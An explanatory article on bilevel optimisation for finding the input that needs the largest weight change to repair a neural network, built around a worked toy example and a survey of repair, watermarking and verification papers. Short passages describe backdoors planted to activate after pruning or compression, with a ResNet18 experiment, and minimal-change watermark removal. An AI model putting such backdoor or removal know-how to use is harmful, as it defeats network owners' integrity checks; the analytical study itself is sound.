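# Finding the input that is most expensive to repair: bilevel optimisation and worst-case inputs in neural networks

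## The problem: which input would need the largest weight change to correct?

A neural network's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for every input. If the output for some input is wrong, an engineer can correct it by changing the weights. Some errors need only a very small change and others need a large one, so the size of the smallest change that works is a natural measure of how entrenched the error is. The problem is to find the input for which that smallest change is largest. This is a nested optimisation, with an inner minimisation over weight changes for each input and an outer maximisation over inputs. Researchers have studied the minimisation a good deal, and nested problems of this general form even more, but they have seldom combined the two for neural networks.

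### A small network and a wrong answer

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and, in most networks, adds a constant called a bias. In every layer except the last, the unit then applies an activation function to the sum. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation, max(0, z), leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero, so a unit is either on or off. The last layer outputs one score per label, and the network assigns the input the label with the highest score.

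Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, use a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) and h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)
- v1 = h1 − h2 and v2 = h2 − h1

At the input (3, 4), the sum for h1 is 3 − 8 = −5, so that unit is off and h1 = 0. The sum for h2 is 6 − 4 = 2, so h2 = 2. The scores are v1 = −2 and v2 = 2, so the network outputs label 2. If the correct label is 1, the deficit at (3, 4) is 4, the amount by which v1 falls short of v2.

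Correcting the network means adding a weight change δ to the weights θ. The toy network has eight weights, so δ is a list of eight numbers. For networks of any size, Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, likewise put all the weights into a single vector and measure the change with a norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. Goldberger and colleagues show a modified toy network in which six of the eight weights change, two by 1 and four by 0.5. This change has size 4 in L1 and size 1 in L∞. Its L2 size, which they don't give, is √3, or about 1.73.

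The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the weights, whereas the L∞ norm takes only the largest, so changing every weight by 1 has the same L∞ size as changing one weight by 1. A large change does not necessarily correct the output. The modified network gives (3, 4) the scores −1 and 1, so it still assigns label 2 after a change of size 4.

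Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, define acceptable outputs with a list of linear inequalities. These can require that label 1 wins or, for networks that output quantities, that the first output lies between 3 and 5. In the toy example, Goldberger and colleagues accept v1 ≥ v2, which allows a tie, while Refaeli and Katz require the wanted score to lead by a small gap μ (0.1 in their example). A strict inequality without a gap would leave no smallest change to find, because for any change that puts label 1 ahead, a slightly smaller one would also put it ahead.

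### Repair cost and its worst case

The repair cost of an input x is the optimum of the inner problem:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x;\theta+\delta) \text{ is acceptable for } x$$

Here f(x; θ+δ) stands for the scores that the changed network gives to x. If the original scores are acceptable already, ρ(x) is zero. The worst-case repair cost over a region X of inputs is then

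$$\max_{x \in X} \rho(x) = \max_{x \in X} \; \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x;\theta+\delta) \text{ is acceptable for } x$$

with a supremum in place of the maximum where no single input attains it. Goldberger and colleagues and Refaeli and Katz define the inner problem for a finite list of inputs that one weight change must correct together. ρ(x) is the case of a list with one entry. Neither paper maximises over inputs.

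For the toy network, the inner problem can be solved by arithmetic, though Goldberger and colleagues do not do this calculation. If all eight weights may change and a tie is enough, ρ(3, 4) is 0.5 in the L1 norm. Changing the weight from x2 to h2 from −1 to −1.5 lowers the sum for h2 to 6 − 6 = 0. Both hidden units are then off and both scores are 0, so label 1 ties. No smaller change works. One alternative is to switch h1 on, which takes a change of more than 1.25 because its sum is −5 and the larger input is only 4. The other is to cancel the effect of h2 through the output weights, which takes a change of 2.

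If the correct class must lead by some positive margin, however small, turning off both hidden units no longer counts as a repair, because both scores are then 0 whatever the output weights are. The smallest repair therefore grows from 0.5 to more than 1.25. Engineers would hardly call turning off the hidden units a correction, which is a good reason to require the margin. The increase also shows how much of ρ comes from the specification rather than from the network.

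The region X contains infinitely many inputs, so the worst-case problem needs a rule that specifies the correct output for all of them. Refaeli and Katz can instead list the right label for each input because their list is finite. Safety properties are rules of this kind. For example, Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair an aircraft collision-avoidance network so that, under stated conditions on its inputs, it would advise a weak turn or no turn.

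The answer can also be infinite if the region is poorly chosen. At the input (0, 0), every weight in the toy network is multiplied by zero, so both scores are 0 whatever the weights are, and no weight change can produce a lead. *A guided tour through the zoo of paired optimization problems* (Stein, 2025) follows the usual convention of setting the minimum to +∞ when nothing satisfies the constraints. Close to (0, 0) a repair exists, but the weight change it requires grows without limit as the input shrinks. A search over a region that contains such points would move towards them, and its answer would reflect the missing biases and the required gap more than any mistake the network had learned.

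### Repair and resilience

The definition also applies when the original answer is correct. If an output counts as acceptable when its label differs from the current one, the same programme measures resilience, and ρ(x) is the smallest weight change that alters the label.

Goldberger and colleagues use it for watermarks, which are secret inputs that a vendor trains a network to label in an unexpected way so that it can recognise the network after selling it. Customers adjust the networks they buy, so a watermark is useful only if the adjusted network still gives it the same label. The paper calls a set of watermarks resilient up to a given distance if every network within that distance of the original gives all of them their original labels. For a single watermark, ρ(x) is the distance at which this stops being true.

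In a network with two labels, the readings give the same number. The weight change of 0.5 that repairs label 2 at (3, 4) is also the resilience of label 2 there, if a tie counts as losing the label. With more labels, the readings can differ. A repair has to produce one particular label, while someone removing a watermark will accept any other label. Removal therefore needs only the smallest weight change that relabels the input, which is never larger than the change needed to repair it to a chosen label.

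Evans and Tanner also look for the smallest weight change that alters the label of a correctly classified input. They study compression, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer digits, deleting some, or replacing a weight matrix with a simpler one. If compression changes the weights by less than this smallest amount, the label stays the same. The same threshold applies to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants to appear only after somebody compresses the network.

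Research on explaining automated decisions includes a problem closer to the full nested one. In *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) consider a customer whose loan application a network has refused. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby application that the network would have approved, for instance one with a higher salary. But the bank may retrain its network before the customer gets the raise, so their method looks for the nearest plausible application that every network within a set L∞ distance of the present one would approve. Like the worst-case repair cost, this involves a search over both inputs and weight changes, but the method only requires a minimum resilience and its objective is to stay close to the original application. To maximise resilience instead, one would drop that objective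 and raise the minimum until only one input met it.

### Why look for the costliest input

A list of failures gives their number but little information about how large a weight change each one needs. If the worst-case input needs only a small change, any failing input can be corrected on its own by a small change, though not necessarily the same one for each. Correcting every input with a single change is a different problem, and needs a change at least as large. If the worst-case input needs a large change, the network contains an error that no small change will remove.

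Refaeli and Katz argue that retraining is often too expensive, may cause errors on inputs the network used to handle correctly, and is impossible without the training data, whereas a small weight change should preserve most of the network's other behaviour. However, the norm of a change is sometimes a poor proxy for the damage it does. When Goldberger and colleagues removed single watermarks with the smallest possible weight change in L1 norm, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 97 to 94 per cent on average, but to 56 per cent in the worst instance.

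A vendor who plants watermarks in a network wants them to be hard to remove, so the best candidate is the input that needs the largest weight change to correct. Of the 100 watermarks that Goldberger and colleagues tested, the hardest to remove needed about 67 per cent more change in the L1 norm than the easiest. Developers of repair tools can also use inputs known to need a large change as test cases, because a tool tested only on failures found by chance may never have been tested on a hard one.

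### A bilevel programme with one objective

An optimisation problem that has another optimisation problem among its constraints is a bilevel programme. Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, in *Bilevel Learning*, write the standard form as

$$\min_{x \in X} F(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in S(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{y \in Y(x)} f(x,y)$$

and describe it as a game in which a leader chooses x and a follower, having seen x, replies with a y that is best for the follower. In the repair problem the leader picks the input and the follower picks the smallest weight change that corrects it. Both care about the same quantity, ‖δ‖. The leader wants it large and the follower wants it small, which makes this a max-min problem.

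Interdiction games are the closest family of problems in operations research. In *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games* (2021), the leader tries to make the follower's best achievable result as bad as possible, typically by removing network links or nodes that the follower needs. Similarly, an input that is hard to repair rules out small weight changes as corrections.

Bilevel programmes can be ambiguous when several replies are equally good for the follower, because the leader's result may depend on which one the follower picks. The optimistic version assumes the follower picks the reply that is best for the leader, the pessimistic version assumes the worst, and the two can have different optimal values. Such ties occur in the repair problem. If only the output weights of the toy network may change, the scores at (3, 4) can be made equal by raising the weight from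 h2 to v1 by 2, lowering the weight from h2 to v2 by 2, or splitting the change of 2 between them. These ties don't affect the leader's payoff, which is the L1 size of the repair and equals 2 in every case. Zare, Özaltın and Prokopyev (2018), in *On a class of bilevel linear mixed-integer programs in adversarial settings*, note that the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide for max-min problems in general. The ambiguity would return if the leader had a different goal, such as finding the repair that most harms accuracy on other inputs, because equally small repairs can differ widely in their side effects.

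The two levels are still linked, but only through the constraint. The objective ‖δ‖ does not contain x; the input determines which weight changes count as valid repairs. If that set were the same for every input, ρ would be constant and there would be nothing to search for. Stein classifies minimax problems whose inner feasible set varies with the outer choice as bilevel problems, and warns against confusing them with saddle-point problems, in which neither side chooses first.

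The order of moves matters here. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) recounts Goktas and Greenwald's observation that the minimax theorem, which in well-behaved cases lets one swap the minimum and the maximum, need not hold when the feasible set depends on the outer choice. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) concludes that such problems are sequential games. In the repair problem, choosing the smallest δ first and then an input that it corrects gives the input in the region that needs the smallest weight change, instead of the one that needs the largest.

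### How this differs from an adversarial example

Adversarial examples are probably the best-known worst-case inputs to neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a point that lies within a stated distance of an original input and that a fixed classifier mislabels. A repair instead keeps the input fixed and changes the weights. In the toy network, an adversarial search starting from (3, 4) could lower x1 from 3 to 2, where both hidden units are off and label 2 no longer leads. The repair of size 0.5 has the same effect on the scores, but it changes a weight and leaves the input at (3, 4).

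Software for checking networks mostly follows the adversarial pattern. A verification query takes a network with fixed weights and a region of inputs, and returns either an input in the region that produces a specified kind of output or a proof that none exists. Goldberger and colleagues instead fixed the inputs and treated the weights as unknowns. In the worst-case repair problem, both can vary. If the input is fixed at (3, 4) and the weights feeding h2 change by w2 and w4, the sum for that unit is 3·(2 + w2) + 4·(−1 + w4), which is linear in the unknowns. If the input can also vary, the sum becomes x1·(2 + w2) + x2·(−1 + w4), which contains products of unknowns even before the first ReLU is applied.

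## The smallest weight change that corrects one input

When the input is fixed, the products of input and weight change are no longer products of two unknowns. The difficulty of the inner problem then depends mainly on how many layers the repair may change. If only the output layer may change, a linear programme gives the exact answer. Changing a single hidden layer requires verification software. The published methods for changing several layers at once use heuristic search or only give bounds on the smallest change.

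### Changing only the output layer

At (3, 4) the hidden units of the toy network output 0 and 2. As long as the hidden layer keeps its weights, these two values are constants, and the scores depend linearly on the output weights. Goldberger and colleagues therefore write the repair as a linear programme, a minimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. With w1 to w4 for the changes to the four output weights and M for the largest absolute change, it reads:

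$$\min M \quad \text{subject to} \quad -M \le w_i \le M, \quad 0(1+w_1) + 2(-1+w_3) \;\ge\; 0(-1+w_2) + 2(1+w_4)$$

The last constraint brings v1 level with v2 and simplifies to w3 − w4 ≥ 2. The smallest solution in the L∞ norm splits this difference equally, with w3 = 1 and w4 = −1, so the repair has size 1.

The same reasoning gives a general formula, although the paper does not derive one. Let h₁, h₂, … be the hidden values that feed the output layer, and let d_j be the deficit of the wanted label against a rival label j, including any required gap. ReLU outputs are never negative. If no weight moves by more than M, the wanted score can therefore rise by at most M times the sum of the hidden values, and the rival's score can fall by at most the same amount. Raising every weight into the wanted label by M and lowering every weight into the other labels by M achieves both limits against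 all rivals simultaneously. For an input with a positive deficit, the repair cost is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\max_j d_j}{2\sum_i h_i}$$

At (3, 4) this is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, as in the linear programme. If the output biases may change too, each behaves like a weight from a unit that always outputs 1, so the sum in the denominator grows by 1. If every hidden unit is off and the biases must stay as they are, no change to the output weights can correct the input.

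In the L1 norm, the smallest repair changes only the weight that connects the most active hidden unit to the wanted label. Its size is the largest deficit divided by the largest hidden value, which is 4 / 2 = 2 at (3, 4). Goldberger and colleagues write that the absolute values in the L1 norm prevent them from using a linear programme, so they use a slower verifier. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that auxiliary variables make both norms linear. The standard method is to write each weight change as the difference of two non-negative variables and minimise the sum of all these variables.

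### The costliest of 100 watermarks

Goldberger and colleagues tested output-layer changes on a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and 10 outputs, so 1,500 weights feed the output layer. For each of 100 watermarks, they computed the smallest change that would make the network give that watermark a different label. In the L∞ norm, the size of this change ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, with an average of 0.34. In the L1 norm, it ranged from 21.56 to 35.91, with an average of 27.95.

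With only 100 candidates, this experiment can solve the worst-case problem by brute force, solving the inner problem for each candidate and taking the largest answer. That approach fails for a region with infinitely many inputs.

The formulas also explain why every minimal change moved its watermark to the label that originally had the second-highest score. Any new label will do here, so the change only has to close the smallest deficit, which is the original label's lead over the runner-up. Goldberger and colleagues conclude that a resilient watermark needs a large lead. According to the formulas, it also needs weak hidden activity, because strong activity lets small weight changes move the scores a long way. The L∞ size of the minimal change depends on the sum of the hidden values and the L1 size on the largest of them, so the watermark that needs the largest change may differ between the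 two norms.

The paper shows that, for one watermark, the L1 solution changed a single weight and the L∞ solution changed almost all 1,500. The formula requires changes to at most 300 of these, the weights feeding the watermark's label and the runner-up. Changing the rest by up to the same amount does not increase the L∞ norm, so the objective did not penalise the extra changes.

Removing several watermarks at once requires a larger weight change than removing one, sometimes much larger. Removing a pair required an L∞ change of 0.43 on average, but one pair required 1.83, although no single watermark required more than 0.38. Removing all 100 required 2.18.

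### Turning a hidden-layer repair into a verification query

Suppose now that the four weights feeding the hidden units may change and the output weights stay as they are. At (3, 4) the scores become

$$v_1 = \text{ReLU}(3w_1 + 4w_3 - 5) - \text{ReLU}(3w_2 + 4w_4 + 2), \qquad v_2 = -v_1$$

Goldberger and colleagues noticed that these expressions describe another ReLU network, one whose inputs are the weight changes. The old input values 3 and 4 now act as weights, and the original sums −5 and 2 act as biases. A change of L∞ size at most r can repair the input exactly when some point in the box −r ≤ wᵢ ≤ r gives v1 ≥ v2, and checking whether such a point exists is an ordinary verification query. The construction works for any single layer, because for a fixed input the earlier layers produce constants and the later layers keep their original weights.

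Each query settles one value of r, so finding the minimum takes a binary search. In the toy network, the sum for h2 can fall by at most 7r. It reaches zero, and the scores tie, when r is 2/7, or about 0.286. A search from 0 to 1 would get a yes at 0.5, a no at 0.25, a yes at 0.375, a yes at 0.3125 and a no at 0.28125. After these five queries, the minimum must lie between 0.28125 and 0.3125. Stopping early still leaves an upper and a lower bound, because every yes comes with a weight change that works and every no is a proof that no change of that size does.

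The drawback is that each query can be slow. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The constructed network has one input for every weight in the changed layer, so changing the hidden layer of the watermark network would require 117,600 inputs. Correcting several inputs at once requires a copy of the network for each. Later layers are easier to change because fewer ReLUs follow them. Goldberger and colleagues changed only output layers in their experiments on the watermarks and in a repair loop for the collision-avoidance network, so their results do not show how the method performs on a hidden layer of realistic size.

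### Changing several layers at once

If the output weights may change as well, the first term of v1 becomes (1 + w5) · ReLU(3w1 + 4w3 − 5). Even if the ReLU is on, expanding this term gives the products w5·w1 and w5·w3. With more layers, the products contain more unknowns. A standard verifier is built for networks with known weights and cannot represent these products, so the construction for a single layer no longer applies.

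A repair can change several layers without multiplying unknowns together if it changes only the biases. Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Incorrect by Construction*, changing the biases in every layer and keeping the weights fixed. A bias is added to a sum, and later layers multiply it only by known weights, so all the constraints remain linear apart from the ReLUs. In the toy network, where all the biases start at zero, lowering the bias of h2 by b reduces h2 to 2 − b. Raising the bias of v1 by b and lowering that of v2 by b adds 2b to v1 − v2, which becomes −2(2 − b) + 2b and reaches zero at b = 1.

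Refaeli and Katz's tool, 3M-DNN, splits the network in two at a hidden layer and proposes new values for the units in that layer. It then changes the first part's weights so that the given input produces these values, and the second part's weights so that these values produce the wanted label. Each change is a single-layer repair that existing methods can solve, and the L1 norm of the total change is the sum of the two repairs' L1 norms.

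Their example has a single input, set to 1. The three hidden layers output (1, 1), (0.01, 100) and (10, 1), and the scores are 11 for label 1 and −11 for label 2. The correction must put label 2 ahead by at least 0.1. The smallest change to a single layer has an L1 norm of 2.21 and changes one output weight from 1 to −1.21. The output-layer formula gives the same figure, dividing the deficit of 22.1, which includes the 0.1 margin, by 10, the largest value in the last hidden layer.

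3M-DNN splits the network at the second hidden layer and sets that layer's target values to (0, 100) instead of (0.01, 100). This takes a weight change of only 0.01, but it removes a value that would otherwise grow to 10 in the next layer. The scores are then 1 and −1, and raising one output weight from −1 to 1.1 completes the repair, for a total weight change of 2.11.

Refaeli and Katz note that a different split or different values might give a smaller change, and in this example one does exist. If the weight that carries the value 100 into the last hidden layer is raised by 0.02, the receiving unit outputs 3 instead of 1. The output weight then has to rise by only 2.033, and the total change over three layers is about 2.063.

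There are infinitely many values to propose, so 3M-DNN searches until a time limit and returns the smallest repair it has found. Refaeli and Katz compared random proposals, a greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search, which balances exploring new options against refining good ones. Both guided searches beat the random one, and the greedy search was usually the better of the two. The size of the repair that 3M-DNN returns is an upper bound on the size of the smallest possible repair. This bound can mislead a search for the input that needs the largest repair, because an input may seem to need a large repair only because 3M-DNN missed a smaller one.

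Allowing more layers to change can never raise the true minimum size of the weight change, because a repair confined to fewer layers is still allowed. Evans and Tanner prove this and illustrate it on a ten-layer linear network. They changed the target label of one training point and retrained the first k layers with a penalty on the size of the weight change. The weight change shrank as k grew.

### Decoupled networks

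Even a single hidden layer is hard to repair because its weights determine both which units are on and what values those units pass forward. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these roles by keeping two copies of the weights. The activation channel always uses the original weights and determines which units are on. The value channel computes the output. If the activation channel has a unit on, the value channel passes on that unit's sum unchanged, even if it is negative. Otherwise, it replaces the sum with zero. Before any repair, this decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

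A repair changes one layer of the value channel. The activation pattern stays the same, so the scores depend linearly on the change:

$$f(x;\delta) = f(x;0) + J\delta$$

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to that layer's weights. The equation is exact for a decoupled network but only approximate for an ordinary one. Finding the smallest L1 or L∞ change to any one layer is then a linear programme, solvable in polynomial time. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which the value channel replaces with their tangent lines.

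The result is the smallest single-layer change that corrects the input in the decoupled network. The original network may need a change of a different size, because changing its weights can also change its activation pattern. The table gives the sizes of the changes for the toy network at (3, 4). Only the output-layer value of 1 comes from a paper, and the rest follow from the same arithmetic.

| Weights that may change | L1, tie accepted | L1, lead required | L∞, tie accepted | L∞, lead required |
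|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 2 | just over 2 | 1 | just over 1 |
| Hidden layer | 0.5 | just over 1.75 | 0.29 | just over 0.71 |
| Hidden layer, decoupled | 0.5 | just over 0.5 | 0.29 | just over 0.29 |

The two hidden-layer rows differ when label 1 must lead. In the ordinary network, h2 cannot fall below zero, so h1 has to switch on as well. In the decoupled network, h2 stays on whatever its sum, so it can go slightly negative, which is enough to put label 1 ahead.

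The decoupled network can also be harder to repair than the ordinary one. At (1, 4) both hidden units are off. In the ordinary network, an L1 change of just over 1.75 would switch on h1 and give label 1 the highest score. In the decoupled network both units stay off, so no change to either layer affects the scores. The size of the smallest decoupled repair is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the size of the smallest ordinary repair in general. But if applying a decoupled repair to the ordinary network leaves the activation pattern at the input unchanged, both networks give the same scores and the repair is valid for both. Evaluating the ordinary network once is enough to check this.

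Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they restricted to nine classes. They wanted it to correctly classify 752 photographs that such networks commonly get wrong. Of the ten layers they tried, seven had a repair that corrected all 752 images, two provably had none, and the solver ran out of time on one. Linear programming can therefore repair much larger networks than those in the watermark study, but the method changes their architecture.

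### An exact formula for one layer

For the L2 norm, Evans and Tanner derive the smallest change to a single layer without any search. They assume that the new scores are given in advance and that the layers after the changed one are locally invertible, so that one can work backwards from the scores to the sums that the changed layer must produce. Let z be the vector of values entering the layer, let g be the map from the layer's sums to the scores, and let y and ỹ be the old and new scores. The layer's sums must change by g⁻¹(ỹ) − g⁻¹(y), which Evans and Tanner call the pre-image difference. Many changes to the weight matrix achieve this, and the smallest is

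$$\Delta W = \left(g^{-1}(\tilde y) - g^{-1}(y)\right) z^{\dagger}$$

where z† is the pseudoinverse of z. For a single input, z† is z transposed and divided by its squared length. The size of the change is therefore the length of the pre-image difference divided by the length of z. Any part of a weight change that acts in directions perpendicular to z adds to the norm without affecting this input, and the pseudoinverse leaves all such parts out.

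In the output layer of the toy network, g is the identity and z is (0, 2). Moving the scores from (−2, 2) to a tie at (0, 0) changes them by (2, −2), which has length 2.83. Dividing by 2, the length of z, gives a weight change of size √2 (about 1.41). The formula again raises one weight by 1 and lowers the other by 1. If the target were (2, −2), the weight change would be twice as large. The repair cost ρ(x) is the minimum over all acceptable scores, so computing it with this formula also requires finding the target that needs the smallest weight change.

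The need for an inverse rules out many repairs of ReLU networks. A ReLU has an inverse only where it is on, and it must be on both before and after the change. The toy network's hidden layer does not meet this condition because h1 is off. When there is no exact inverse, Evans and Tanner use a substitute that still produces the target scores, which gives an upper bound. For language models, they replace the inverse with a linear approximation, which gives an estimate without a guarantee.

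They tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. Its activation function, LeakyReLU, shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero, so it is invertible. They took one correctly classified point and set a target output in which the runner-up class scored just above the point's own label. They then tried to change the predicted label by training one layer at a time, with a penalty λ on the squared size of the weight change.

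| Layer changed | Minimum from the formula | Found by training, λ = 1 | Found by training, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043, label unchanged |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126, label unchanged |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130, label unchanged |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 |

No successful change was smaller than the formula's minimum. With λ = 1, training changed the label in every layer, but the weight changes were larger than necessary, nearly four times the minimum in layer 5. With λ = 100, the changes in layers 4 and 5 were within 7 per cent of the minimum, but training failed to change the label in the other three layers. With λ = 200, it failed in all five. The repair size estimated by training therefore depends heavily on the penalty, and an estimate from a single setting can be several times too high.

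The test covers one input and one choice of target scores. In the last layer, the near-tie is the target that needs the smallest weight change, so 0.105 is the minimum for switching to the runner-up, apart from a tiny margin. In earlier layers, a different target might have a closer pre-image, and a smaller change might then be enough.

### A lower bound for any set of layers

Evans and Tanner also give a bound that needs no inverse and allows every layer to change. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that changing the weights by some amount moves the vector of scores by at most L times that amount. Take a correctly classified input whose label leads the runner-up by a margin γ. To lose the lead, two scores have to move by γ relative to each other. If the score vector moves by a distance s, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·s. Any weight change that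 alters the label must therefore satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The same argument applies to repair, with the largest deficit in place of the margin. If only the output layer may change, L is the length of z. At (3, 4) the bound is then 4 / (√2 × 2) = √2, which equals the exact size of the smallest correcting change. In general the bound is lower than that size, because the two are equal only when the weight change moves the scores as far as possible and in exactly the right direction.

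Evans and Tanner applied the bound to ResNet18, an image classifier, after planting a backdoor that pruning would activate. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and sparsity is the percentage of weights set to zero. For one image with a margin of 2.55, the bound guaranteed that the label would not change at 10 per cent sparsity. It no longer guaranteed this at 11 per cent, but the label did not change until 17 per cent. At 17 per cent, the weight change had a norm of 0.0914, about 29 times the smallest norm at which the bound allows the label to change.

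A loose bound explains only part of this gap. Pruning moves the weights in one direction, and a much smaller change in another direction may also change the label. The experiment therefore shows only that the smallest change for this image is at most 0.0914. The lower limit of about 0.0032 is less certain than a proven bound, because Evans and Tanner estimate L from the derivatives at the original weights, while the proof needs a constant that also holds for the changed weights. They describe the result as a provable threshold under their assumptions, which for ResNet18 include this estimate.

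### Does a small change leave other inputs alone?

Repair methods minimise the weight change to try to preserve the network's behaviour on other inputs. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, object that a small change does not guarantee this. Their counterexample is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two labels, which misclassifies the point (9, 0). Raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects it but, according to the paper, also changes the label of (100, 20), which had been correct. The printed numbers do not give this result, but they do if one transposes the second weight matrix and replaces the second point with (100, 2).

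The objection holds for these corrections. The weight multiplies the first input, so changing it by 0.01 adds 0.09 to the hidden unit's sum at (9, 0) but 1 at (100, 2). More generally, the norm of a weight change doesn't account for the values that the changed weights multiply on other inputs, which can be much larger than those on the repaired input.

The watermark study shows the same problem in a trained network. Removing one watermark with the smallest L1 change usually did little harm but occasionally did a great deal. The smallest L∞ changes did more harm on average, but their effect varied less, and accuracy always stayed between 86 and 88 per cent. When Goldberger and colleagues removed five watermarks together, average accuracy was 59 per cent with L∞ changes and 86 per cent with L1 changes. Each repair was the smallest possible in its own norm, but the damage depended heavily on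 the choice of norm.

Side effects may also fall mainly on inputs similar to those targeted. In one experiment, an L1 change aimed at five watermarks removed 80 of the 100 watermarks without a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. Papusha and colleagues changed the biases of a digit classifier so that it would label one image of a 1 as a 7, while ten other images kept their labels. Accuracy fell considerably on 1s and less on the other digits.

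Sotoudeh and Thakur provide the best evidence in favour of small changes. They repaired SqueezeNet on all 752 photographs, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points when they changed the layer whose repair reduced it least. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new images, reduced it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm, because fine-tuning changed every layer and the repair changed only one. Their results on foggy MNIST digits are less favourable. Minimal repairs of the last layer, using 100 pairs of clean and foggy images, reduced accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning reduced it by 31.4 points with one learning rate but only 3.2 with another. The second rate also improved accuracy on other foggy digits more than the minimal repair did.

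Majd and colleagues propose minimising the network's original training loss instead, with the corrections as constraints and a smaller term for the largest weight change. This requires training data, which many repair methods try to do without, and repairs would then be measured by lost accuracy. The inputs whose repair loses the most accuracy could be quite different from those that need the largest weight changes, since the L1 changes that removed single watermarks varied much less in size than in the damage they did.

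## How the repair cost varies from input to input

A search cannot solve the inner problem for every input in a region that contains infinitely many, so it has to rely on how ρ(x) changes with x. The toy network is small enough to work this out by hand. Goldberger and colleagues use it only with the input (3, 4), so the regions and costs below extend their example and do not come from their paper.

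### The most wrong input and the costliest one

Take the box of inputs with x1 between 2 and 4 and x2 between 0 and 1. Label 1 is right everywhere, a tie is enough, and only the output weights may change, with the change measured in the L∞ norm. In this box h1 = x1 − 2·x2 and h2 = 2·x1 − x2. The deficit is therefore 2(x1 + x2), and the hidden values add up to 3(x1 − x2). Dividing the deficit by twice this sum gives

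$$\rho(x) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{3(x_1 - x_2)}$$

| Input | Deficit | Sum of hidden values | Repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 6 | 1/3 |
| (4, 0) | 8 | 12 | 1/3 |
| (4, 1) | 10 | 9 | 5/9 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The deficit is largest at (4, 1), but the most expensive input to repair is (2, 1). The hidden values at (2, 1) sum to a third of the total at (4, 1), so the same weight change moves the scores only a third as far. Choosing the input with the largest deficit would therefore give a worst-case repair cost of 5/9 instead of the correct value, 1.

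Multiplying both coordinates by the same number leaves the repair cost unchanged, because the deficit and the hidden values grow in proportion. The cost therefore depends only on the ratio x2/x1. It rises with this ratio, from 1/3 along the bottom edge of the box to 1 at (2, 1), where the ratio reaches 1/2.

### Kinks and jumps

The formula soon stops holding outside the box. With x1 held at 2, the repair cost climbs more and more steeply as x2 rises from 0 to 1, where h1 turns off. From x2 = 1 to x2 = 4, the deficit is 2·h2 and the hidden values add up to h2, so the cost stays at 1. The graph therefore has a kink at x2 = 1 and is flat after it, and a gradient search that starts on the flat part has no direction to follow.

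Such kinks are common in ReLU networks. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) studies the search for inputs that maximise a network's output. Each activation pattern holds on a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of units. The gradient at an input describes only the polytope around it, so even a small step can land where the gradient no longer applies. The repair cost has the same boundaries, because the deficit and the hidden values both depend on the activation pattern.

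The repair cost also has kinks where no unit of the original network switches. One appears when the repair may change the hidden weights instead of the output weights. For positive inputs with x2 below x1, the smallest L∞ repair raises the sum for h1 and lowers the sum for h2 until they are equal, which always takes a change of 1/2. Once x2 exceeds x1, turning h2 off takes a smaller change of (2·x1 − x2)/(x1 + x2), or 2/7 at (3, 4). The kink lies on the line x1 = x2, while the original units switch on the lines x1 = 2·x2 and x2 = 2·x1, so a method that tracks only the original activation pattern would miss it.

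The repair cost can also jump. With output-layer repair and x1 = 2, the second hidden unit turns off at x2 = 4. Both scores are then 0, so label 1 ties without any repair and the cost drops from 1 to 0.

The repair cost can also jump where the correct label changes inside the region. Suppose that, in the original box, label 1 is correct where x2 is below 0.5 and label 2 is correct elsewhere. The repair cost approaches 5/9 as the input approaches (2, 0.5) from below, but it is zero at (2, 0.5). Every input in the box has a repair cost below 5/9, so the worst-case repair cost of 5/9 is a supremum that no input attains.

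### Inputs that no weight change can correct

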